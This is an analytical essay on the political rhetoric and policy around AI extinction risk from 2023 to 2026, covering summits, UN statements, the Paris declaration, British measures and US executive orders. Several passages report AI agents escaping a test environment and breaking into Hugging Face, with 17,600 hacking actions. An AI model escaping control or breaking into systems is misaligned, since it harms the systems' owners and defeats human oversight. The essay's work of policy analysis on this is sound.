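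Rivalry with China made growth seem more urgent. Two weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a model that rivalled the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. In his speech at the summit, Vance warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes, and CyberScoop (2025) judged that the administration had put innovation and competition with China ahead of safety. In 2024, Chinese and American scientists were still issuing joint warnings of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). The rivalry seems to have affected what politicians would say much more than what scientists believed.

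New governments explain why the change was so abrupt in Britain and America, since Starmer and Vance both defined themselves against their predecessors. But the change began before those governments took office. When the leaders agreed their bland text in Seoul, Sunak was still prime minister and was co-hosting the session with South Korea's president, and Biden was still in the White House. New governments also don't explain why von der Leyen said less about extinction, since she stayed in office throughout.

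Some evidence suggests that company lobbying led leaders to say less about extinction, but it is thin. Companies had fought particular laws, such as California's SB 1047, and their public message had also changed. Sam Altman, who proposed to the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models, told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Leaders had relied heavily on developers' warnings in 2023, so a calmer message from developers would have weakened the leaders' case. But Altman's second appearance came after the speeches in London and Paris, so it could not have influenced them. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift", which shows that business approved of the speech but not that business influenced it.

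The lack of an accident probably mattered, though no leader gave it as a reason. Matt Clifford had described the summer of 2023 as the calm before the storm, but the next generation of models arrived without a catastrophe. This would not much reassure someone who believes the extinction argument, which is about systems more capable than those of 2024. In politics, however, the risk of extinction has to compete for attention with harms that voters can already see. Several leaders returned to the subject after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which supports this explanation.

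The idea that audiences had grown tired of warnings has the least evidence. Journalists did notice the change of subject. Leila Fadel, a host on the American radio network NPR, said the summit was "becoming less and less about safety" when she introduced Shivaram (2025), *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*. But she was describing the speakers, not the public. The poll that Oli Ritchie cites found a large British majority for an AI regulator, which suggests that people had not lost interest in the subject.

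### The appeals of late 2025

Two public appeals in autumn 2025 gave leaders a chance to take up the subject again. On 22 September, as the UN's high-level week began, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviours and uses, and to make the bans enforceable. Suggested examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia signed.

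A month later the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and more radical statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser.

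No serving president or prime minister seems to have endorsed either text. Two days after the first appeal, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Other governments preferred to talk, and on 25 September the President of the General Assembly helped to launch the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). This UN forum, which accompanies the scientific panel the Assembly had voted for in August, lets governments discuss rules but has no power to make them.

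Most of the governments concerned next agreed on a common text on AI at the New Delhi summit, four months after the superintelligence statement. They did not mention red lines or superintelligence in it.

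## What brought the subject back in 2026, and what followed?

Leaders began to warn about AI again in September 2026, seven months after 87 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". Over the summer, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and people inside the leading companies had started asking for development to slow down. Between 17 September and 4 December, King Charles III, the British prime minister Andy Burnham and leaders from about twenty other countries issued warnings, alone or jointly. The strongest word any of them seems to have used was "existential". Britain has since allocated more money and set up a Cabinet committee, but it has no AI bill, and neither the United States nor China has signed the joint texts.

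### Incidents and insiders

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network, as testers had told it to. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. In 2024, politicians could easily put off dealing with the danger because nothing had gone badly wrong, but now something had, though nobody was hurt.

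On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. He had told colleagues in a message that unchecked development of superintelligent AI created "a risk of causing human extinction". Gioino (2026) reported in *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* that news of the resignation spread quickly online and that lawmakers in Washington began to discuss stronger federal oversight.

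Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded with an essay in which he said the industry might need to slow its work and proposed that companies and countries coordinate the slowdown. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. This was a change from 2023, when neither Altman nor Amodei was among the prominent signatories of the letter calling for a pause. Amodei said in a second essay, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

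It is hard to say which of these events mattered most, because they happened close together, just before the UN's annual gathering of leaders. The gathering explains why so many leaders spoke in the same week, but not why they chose this subject. Their joint statement, published as President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), suggests that the incidents prompted them. It mentions AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" before it mentions the warnings of scientists and executives. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) gives both the incidents and the warnings as reasons why AI became a major topic that week.

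### King Charles at Dumfries House

The king spoke on 17 September at Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. His guests included Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief; and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. He called the substance and pace of AI "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He said they should urgently consider the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and asked whether "we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late".

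This is grade 2. In his video message to the Bletchley summit in 2023, the king mentioned only "significant risks", which was grade 4. The danger he described this time was misuse. The headline on Gioino's report, that it could soon be too late to rein in the technology, suggests machines escaping their makers' control, but the king was talking about people who might get hold of them. His "means of control" could equally be checks on users or ways to stop a system. Misuse is one of the two routes in the extinction argument, so the grade stands.

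The king named no company or country. He asked his guests to think about the "fundamental principles" that should guide AI and about how to build international cooperation. Huang spoke after him and repeated his view that each company is responsible for releasing its products safely and that a coordinated pause is not the answer.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Four days later, on the eve of the UN debate, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland led a group of governments in issuing the Call. The other signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, William Ruto of Kenya, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. News reports gave the number of countries as 21 or 22. The list on the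 Finnish president's website has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Nineteen of the signatories were leaders, and the other three were the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

They said that frontier AI posed "serious risks to safety and security" if people did not manage it properly, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is grade 4, because they demanded human control without saying that people might lose it. They came closest to that claim when they reported that leading scientists and executives feared development could outpace "our ability to manage emerging risks". Von der Leyen, who had read the word "extinction" to the European Parliament three years earlier, put her name to this much milder statement.

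The requests were more ambitious than the wording:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds".

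The leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not promise to pass laws. This is odd because only a legislature can make a test mandatory, since a company can later drop a rule it imposes on itself. Eight of the twenty countries are in the European Union, where the AI Act already obliges developers of the most powerful models to test them. The other twelve countries offered no comparable requirement.

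The third request would be the hardest to carry out. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as completing a particular cyberattack without help. It fits the danger better than a compute threshold, but somebody has to test a finished or half-finished model to find out whether it has crossed the threshold. The institution would therefore need access to models that belong mostly to American and Chinese companies, and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing. Burnham had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, and France was about to convene the Security Council on AI. Britain and France may each have preferred an initiative of their own.

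The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter in 2023, praised parts of the Call but thought it too weak. Its policy director called the proposal for an international institution and the companies' offer to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps, but we need more" (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). He wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware verification, meaning technical ways of checking how others use their AI chips, so that China and the United States could one day trust each other to keep a deal. He warned governments against giving the companies a "liability shield", or protection from lawsuits, as part of any bargain.

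The institute's president had been more forceful a few days earlier. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) said every country should immediately require licences before a company develops or releases a system, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and bar from the market companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

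The criticism is fair about what the signatories could do on their own. Germany or Australia could require licences or change its liability law without waiting for the UN, and the Call commits neither to do so. But smaller countries have little leverage. If Iceland or Moldova demanded a licence from OpenAI, the company could decide not to sell there. Exclusion from the market would hurt a developer only if large economies acted together, and several signatories were at least as worried about being left without the technology. They said in the Call that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

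### The United Nations, 22 and 23 September

António Guterres gave his farewell address to the General Assembly the next day. Aguirre noted that he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that he also proposed a risk management framework for all UN members, backed by independent oversight, and said that the danger was "technology without accountability". The reported passages do not include the word "existential", which he had used in 2023 and 2024, so they are grade 4. His proposals were more specific than before.

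The other leaders quoted by China Daily each had different concerns. Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to audit the models it uses without depending on "a handful of private actors". He also said France meant to take part in the race. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a few technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and going around the UN, and said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more concerned that AI would deepen inequality, and offered to host a global AI hub. All three are grade 4. Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to control AI.

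Volodymyr Zelenskiy of Ukraine came closer to the argument about control, but only in relation to war. He said there was "already a real possibility" that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that peace had to come before then. His warning is grade 3 and concerns weapons that people choose to launch, not a system that escapes control.

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into, spoke to the Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." These were the plainest statements of the week, at grades 2 and 3, and came from the two speakers with the most to lose from a strict regulator. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what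 models can do, and to set common standards for testing for misuse and loss of control.

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, responded, "We cannot ignore them because they are right" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). This went further than anything a British minister said in 2023, when Sunak passed on the developers' warning but added that some experts thought it would never come true. Miliband's French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with the beginning of the atomic age and with HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Neither minister was a national leader or had to attract investors that day.

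Leaders faced the same problem as in 2023, since the people giving the warning were the people building the systems. A company that asks for regulation may hope to shape it, and Brakel's worry about a liability shield is one example. But the warning no longer depended only on the companies' word, because a UN panel of scientists had described the Hugging Face breach two days earlier.

### The Paris declaration

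Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November. All but France had already signed the Call. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, as did four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) do not include Google, Meta or Musk's xAI, though others can still sign.

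The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". That is grade 3, whereas the February 2025 statement from the previous Paris meeting, which far more countries signed, reached only grade 4.

Evaluators can find it hard to compare results. For example, testers in another country who have built a different network and count success differently can learn little from AISI's success rate for Mythos Preview. Under the declaration, the signatories would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and keep a public collection of methods and results. This is probably the most useful promise anyone made in these weeks, because a shared rule on capability thresholds would first need comparable measurements.

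They also committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, checked by independent evaluators. How enforceable this is depends on the country. France, Finland and the Netherlands apply the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, where federal testing is voluntary. A company that broke the commitment there would face embarrassment and any penalties under state law.

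### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Burnham's warnings went further than those of any other serving prime minister in this period. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other Commons committees. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told them that AISI believed, though it was not certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He said that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". AISI had written to him the day before, and he had the letter published that afternoon.

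In the Prime Minister's Office press release *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The second quotation alone would be grade 4, but the first is a claim about what could happen, so the whole statement is grade 3. In 2023, Sunak had put loss of control at the end of his list of dangers, as an unlikely extreme. Burnham made preventing it the main purpose of Britain's year in charge of the G20.

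That year is to end with a "Manchester Compact", which leaders would ratify at a summit in the city in November 2027. Burnham wants it to rest on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
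- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The first guardrail is about loss of control and the last mostly about misuse. The other two resemble Californian law and promises that companies made in Seoul. There is still no public decision on whether the Compact would bind anyone.

The hearing came a few days after a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. Burnham told the MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools". His press office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this, and that investigations were continuing. Nobody had yet established who was responsible.

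If the account is right, the attack is an example of people using AI to do harm, and it gives no evidence that AI is escaping human control, which was Burnham's main theme. But MPs could now point to a harm that their constituents had felt.

### The ten principles

On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published the Dumfries House Principles. It had drawn them up in confidential talks with people who came to the king's September meeting and others. There are ten, which Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrased:

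1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. It must serve people and the environment.
3. Caution at the frontier is common sense.
4. Power over the technology should not go unaccountable.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
8. Its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.
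9. It can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

The document also states that developers must deal with unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", which ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) took for its headline. That makes the document grade 2, the same as the king's own speech. The king was less dramatic at the Buckingham Palace reception for the launch, which Burnham attended. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the question had become "even more acute" since September and that the future would "remain ours to shape".

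It isn't clear that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), is more cautious and lists companies whose people helped develop the principles. The difference matters because signing is at least a promise to follow them.

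The foundation said it did not aim to prescribe a system of regulation. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. Nvidia took part too, though its chief executive had told the king in September that safety was for each company to manage. Since companies with such different views can all welcome the text, it probably does not require much of any of them. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers would have to turn the principles into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure someone can step in when it goes wrong.

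Even so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a leader asking for something and getting it. The king asked for principles in September, and by December some of the same people had written them. The foundation's director said the gathering would not have been possible without his "unique convening power". His invitation probably mattered more than his speech, since the companies had agreed to come before they heard what he would say.

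### Do leaders speak more mildly together?

| Statement in 2026 | Grade | Who signed or spoke | What they promised or asked for | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House, 17 September | 2 | King Charles | Asked companies to consider principles | No |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 4 | 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission | Asked for mandatory testing, shared incident reports and a study of a new institution | No |
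| General Assembly, from 22 September | 4, except Zelenskiy at 3 | Guterres, Macron, Lula, Lee, Zelenskiy | Guterres asked for a UN risk framework with independent oversight | No |
| Security Council, 23 September | 2 and 3 | Amodei and Altman, who are not leaders | Asked for safeguards; Amodei wanted common testing standards | No |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | 3 | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | Promised common evaluation methods and published results | Only where national law already requires it |
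| Liaison Committee, 30 November | 3 | Burnham | Promised a Cabinet committee and a G20 compact | The committee is in his power; the compact has no text yet |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December | 2 | Ditchley Foundation, with company participants | Ten values | No |

The three joint texts in the table have grades 4, 3 and 2, and the leaders who spoke alone range over the same three grades, with most of them at 4. Joint texts were therefore not consistently milder than speeches, though one would expect them to be, because any signatory can veto a phrase. The Call fits that expectation, and so does the contrast in 2023 between Sunak's speech, which quoted the word "extinction", and the Bletchley Declaration, which went no further than "catastrophic".

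A better comparison takes the same person in both settings. Macron's General Assembly speech was grade 4, while the declaration France signed seven weeks later was grade 3, so he was milder alone. The king's speech and his guests' principles have the same grade. Altman spoke of losing control in New York, and the declaration OpenAI signed in Paris uses nearly the same words. Amodei was blunter in person. Von der Leyen was much blunter alone, but that was in 2023, and her speeches had grown milder by the time she signed the Call. Two of these five cases support the expectation that speakers are blunter alone, and one contradicts it.

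The number of governments might matter more than whether they signed. Twenty countries produced grade 4, six produced grade 3, and the principles, with no government as a formal party, reached grade 2. But 28 countries and the EU agreed on "catastrophic" at Bletchley, while ten countries and the EU agreed only on "a broad range of risks" at Seoul in 2024. Who writes the text also seems to matter. In Paris the phrase "loss of control" appears in a passage about how to test models, in a document that Bengio and several safety groups also signed. At Seoul, the ministers' statement was more explicit than their leaders'. Such phrases are accepted more easily when specialists put them in a technical clause.

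The table also gives some reason not to judge the texts by their wording alone. The Call has the mildest language of the three joint texts but the largest requests, including mandatory testing and perhaps a new international institution. The principles contain the word "existential" but no requests that a government or court could check. The sample is small, but it suggests that strong language is easy to agree to when no obligation comes with it.

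### What Britain has done

Four British measures followed or accompanied the warnings. Some had begun before Burnham's statement, so it can't take the credit for all of them.

The largest is £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The Prime Minister's Office listed it on 30 November as something already done, so the appearance before MPs cannot have caused it, though the September statements might have. The money has to cover testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no breakdown. If all of it went to AISI, it would fund the institute for more than seven years at its current £66 million a year. But most of the listed purposes are about defending computer systems, so AISI's share is likely to be much smaller.

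Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one can settle disputes between departments, for example if the technology department wants investment and the Home Office is worried about criminals using AI. Its task is to "unlock the opportunities" of AI as well as to manage it safely. It is less than a week old, so it is too early to judge.

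He offered AISI's expertise to other countries, to help them make frontier models safe, and to companies that want independent evaluation. AISI will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This could be valuable to governments without a testing body, and it responds to the request in the Call for trusted evaluation in every region, although Britain did not sign the Call. But AISI can only share what it learns from models it can test, and the White House's attempt in September to delay its access to new American models showed how much this depends on Washington's goodwill.

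The last is the Manchester Compact, which is still a plan. The idea is older than the November warnings. Burnham talked in September of brokering a global agreement, and Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency. AISI's letter and the attack on the DWP later gave the plan a name and more urgency.

Most of Burnham's announcements about domestic defences concerned hacking. He ordered an inquiry into the attack on the DWP and a review of every department's cyber defences, and he promised a National Cyber Action Plan for 9 December. The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These are sensible measures against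 people who misuse AI, and a government would want most of them even if it had never heard the extinction argument. None would let an official stop a company from training a system that improves itself, the danger Burnham said was coming closer.

### What has not happened

A British AI bill would have been the obvious response to Burnham's own warning. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, Narayan listed the government's policy as AISI, a larger industry of private firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". An MP then suggested that AI could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats, and asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough. Under the government's approach, a hospital regulator, for example, oversees the AI that hospitals use, but nobody regulates the underlying model. The Hugging Face breach, the resignations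 and the speeches came after that exchange. As of December, the government has a Cabinet committee and more money for testing, but the legal position of the companies that build frontier models in Britain has not changed.

Burnham has a fair reason for putting international principles first. Most frontier models come from abroad, and a British law could bind their makers only when they did business in Britain. But his timetable is hard to reconcile with the warning that AI that builds its own successors has come much closer in recent months. If that is right, a summit in November 2027 may be too late, and a domestic law requiring companies to report such work could be in force sooner. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, also doubted Burnham's timetable for pushing for safeguards before the summit, which, judging by his first four months in office, "could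 shift dramatically".

The agreement of the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, is also missing. Neither signed the Call or the Paris declaration. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the Manchester Compact or insist on wording as soft as New Delhi's. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming cliques in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models.

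## What have the presidents of the United States and China said and done?

Neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping seems to have warned that AI could kill everyone. Trump has ridiculed the idea, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the people who warn of it had already been wrong about climate change. But three months earlier, his government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, a stronger step than Rishi Sunak or Ursula von der Leyen took after quoting the CAIS statement. Xi says that AI must stay under human control, and his regulators decide which chatbots the Chinese public may use. The two governments' stated reasons for acting are mostly hacking, rivalry with each other and, in China, control of information, while loss of control of AI has played little part.

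### Trump on the "most dangerous thing out there"

As a candidate, Trump sounded alarmed about AI. In an interview with Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business, which The Washington Times (2024) reported on 2 February, he called it "maybe the most dangerous thing out there" and "so scary", and said there was no real solution. His example was a fake video in which he appeared to promote somebody's product. The statement is grade 4 because, despite the strong language, the danger he had in mind was fraud.

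On his first day back in office, Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rules. At the UN in September 2025, he proposed using AI to check that countries were keeping to the ban on biological weapons, according to *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*, a post on the lawyer's blog dwkcommentaries.

The "kill switch" remark came in another interview with Bartiromo, broadcast on 15 April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had just called in the heads of the big banks because criminals might use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to hack the banks. Trump told her the threat was "not systemic, we'll work it out". Later she asked whether the government should have safeguards, and whether there should be "a kill switch for some of these AI agents". The transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026)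 gives his answer as "There should be but let me say we're leading in AI". He then talked about China and power plants.

Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported this as a banking story and quoted only the first three words of Trump's answer. Campaigners took a broader view. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called Trump "exactly right" that people need an off-switch so that they never lose control of advanced AI. He wanted the switch built into the chips, so that they could be shut down remotely like a lost phone.

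Bartiromo, not Trump, mentioned losing control, and the worry they were discussing was theft. A kill switch would help against a criminal using an AI agent to rob a bank only if someone else held the switch, such as the company running the model or the maker of the chips, and Trump did not say who should. The remark is grade 4 at most.

### The order Trump cancelled and the order he signed

Trump was due to sign an order on the most powerful AI models on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present in the Oval Office, but he called it off a few hours beforehand because he did not like parts of the text. He told reporters that he would not risk the American lead over China and everyone else (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and former adviser to a Democratic-led Senate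 committee, attributed the reversal to rival factions in the administration. She thought it reasonable to test the best models before release, but saw a real risk that slow tests would hold developers back.

Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. The government had considered a review period of 90 days and cut it to 30, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The process is meant to work like this:

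1. Agencies develop a secret set of tests of how well models can hack, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-making, has the final say.
3. If it does, the developer can let the government use the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
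4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can find and repair weak points in systems such as power grids.

All of this is voluntary. The section does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance, according to a clause quoted in the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

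The order identifies models by what they can do, which avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. But hacking is the only ability it measures, so it wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developers or copied itself without permission if that model was mediocre at hacking. Because the tests are classified, outside researchers can't point out what the tests miss.

The order's stated reasons fit its narrow scope. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The order opens by praising the country's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service, it reflects a view of AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

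### Anthropic's models disappear

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The company restored them on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that does not know its customers' nationalities may have to switch a model off for everyone.

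The government cited national security. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were really so frightened by the model, and suspected that they were punishing Anthropic, which had been quarrelling with them over limits on the military use of Claude. The government had already named the company a supply-chain risk. But two weeks later officials also put pressure on OpenAI, with which they had no such dispute. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. It added that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", as reported in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic may explain why officials treated it more harshly, but it can't explain the whole policy.

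RANE, a risk consultancy, warned that these restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese companies sell abroad. Trump had cancelled his own order in May for much the same reason.

### Is this licensing?

The United States has no formal licensing system for AI, which would require companies to get permission before releasing a product. Critics from quite different political camps say it has one in practice.

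The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day OpenAI gave way. The paper argued that the voluntary scheme was really an involuntary system of prior approval, and cited Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called the scheme voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In both accounts, a company could in theory refuse but would be unwise to. Mondaq adds that a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

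Just Security disagrees about the law, arguing that a president cannot create a licensing system without an act of Congress or an existing statutory power. The order does not invoke such a power, so the courts would quickly stop any attempt to enforce it as a licence. This is a good argument about the order, but the Commerce Department did not need the order to withdraw Anthropic's models. It used export controls, which have a statutory basis and already work by granting and refusing licences. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model knows that the department can do this again.

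The result seems closer to licensing than the order's wording implies, but it lacks the published criteria and clear way to appeal that make a licensing system tolerable to the companies under it. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it private, and The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release details. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the arrangement a "shadow AI policy", made up of separate interventions without clear rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand favours in return for approval.

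Supporters of strict AI regulation also have little reason to be pleased, because officials can stop a model whenever they like, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would stop one for resisting correction.

### "We're looking at controls"

In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. On 29 July, with Nvidia's head Jensen Huang in the room, a reporter asked Trump about controls on AI, and he replied, "We're looking at controls." According to *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026), he also said that AI was "freewheeling a little bit", but that China had "virtually no controls" and he did not want restrictions that would put America second.

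Hugging Face had counted 17,600 hacking actions by the escaped models over about four days, so Trump was responding to a real case of AI acting against its makers' wishes. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* (2026) linked his remark to both the breach and the open letter from AI company employees who wanted to be able to slow development. The remark is the closest he has come to treating loss of control as a reason for policy. No new public rule followed, and his message had changed by September.

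### "Kill us all"

When Trump spoke at the UN on 22 September, António Guterres had already spoken there of AI agents "going rogue". Less than a week earlier, Geoffrey Hinton had told senators that Congress had about a year to act (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The White House had not published a transcript by the evening of Trump's speech, and news outlets' versions differ slightly. Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026) has the longest version.

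Trump said that his country rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said that the people who used to claim global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all" and that robots would attack. He linked the same people to open borders and to the investigations into his ties with Russia and Ukraine. He also said that whoever won the race for AI would win, and that he would not hold back something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

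No other leader seems to have stated the extinction claim so plainly that week, and Trump did so only to mock it. The grades of wording apply only to warnings, so his passage has no grade. He did not dispute any step of the argument. He said the people making it had been wrong before, but the facts don't support this. The 2018 UN climate report set out what it would take to keep warming to 1.5 degrees and did not predict that everyone would die, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The people warning about AI are also not the same people who warned about climate change. They include the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had recently asked for more regulation and a slower pace, as Kovac (2026) points out in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

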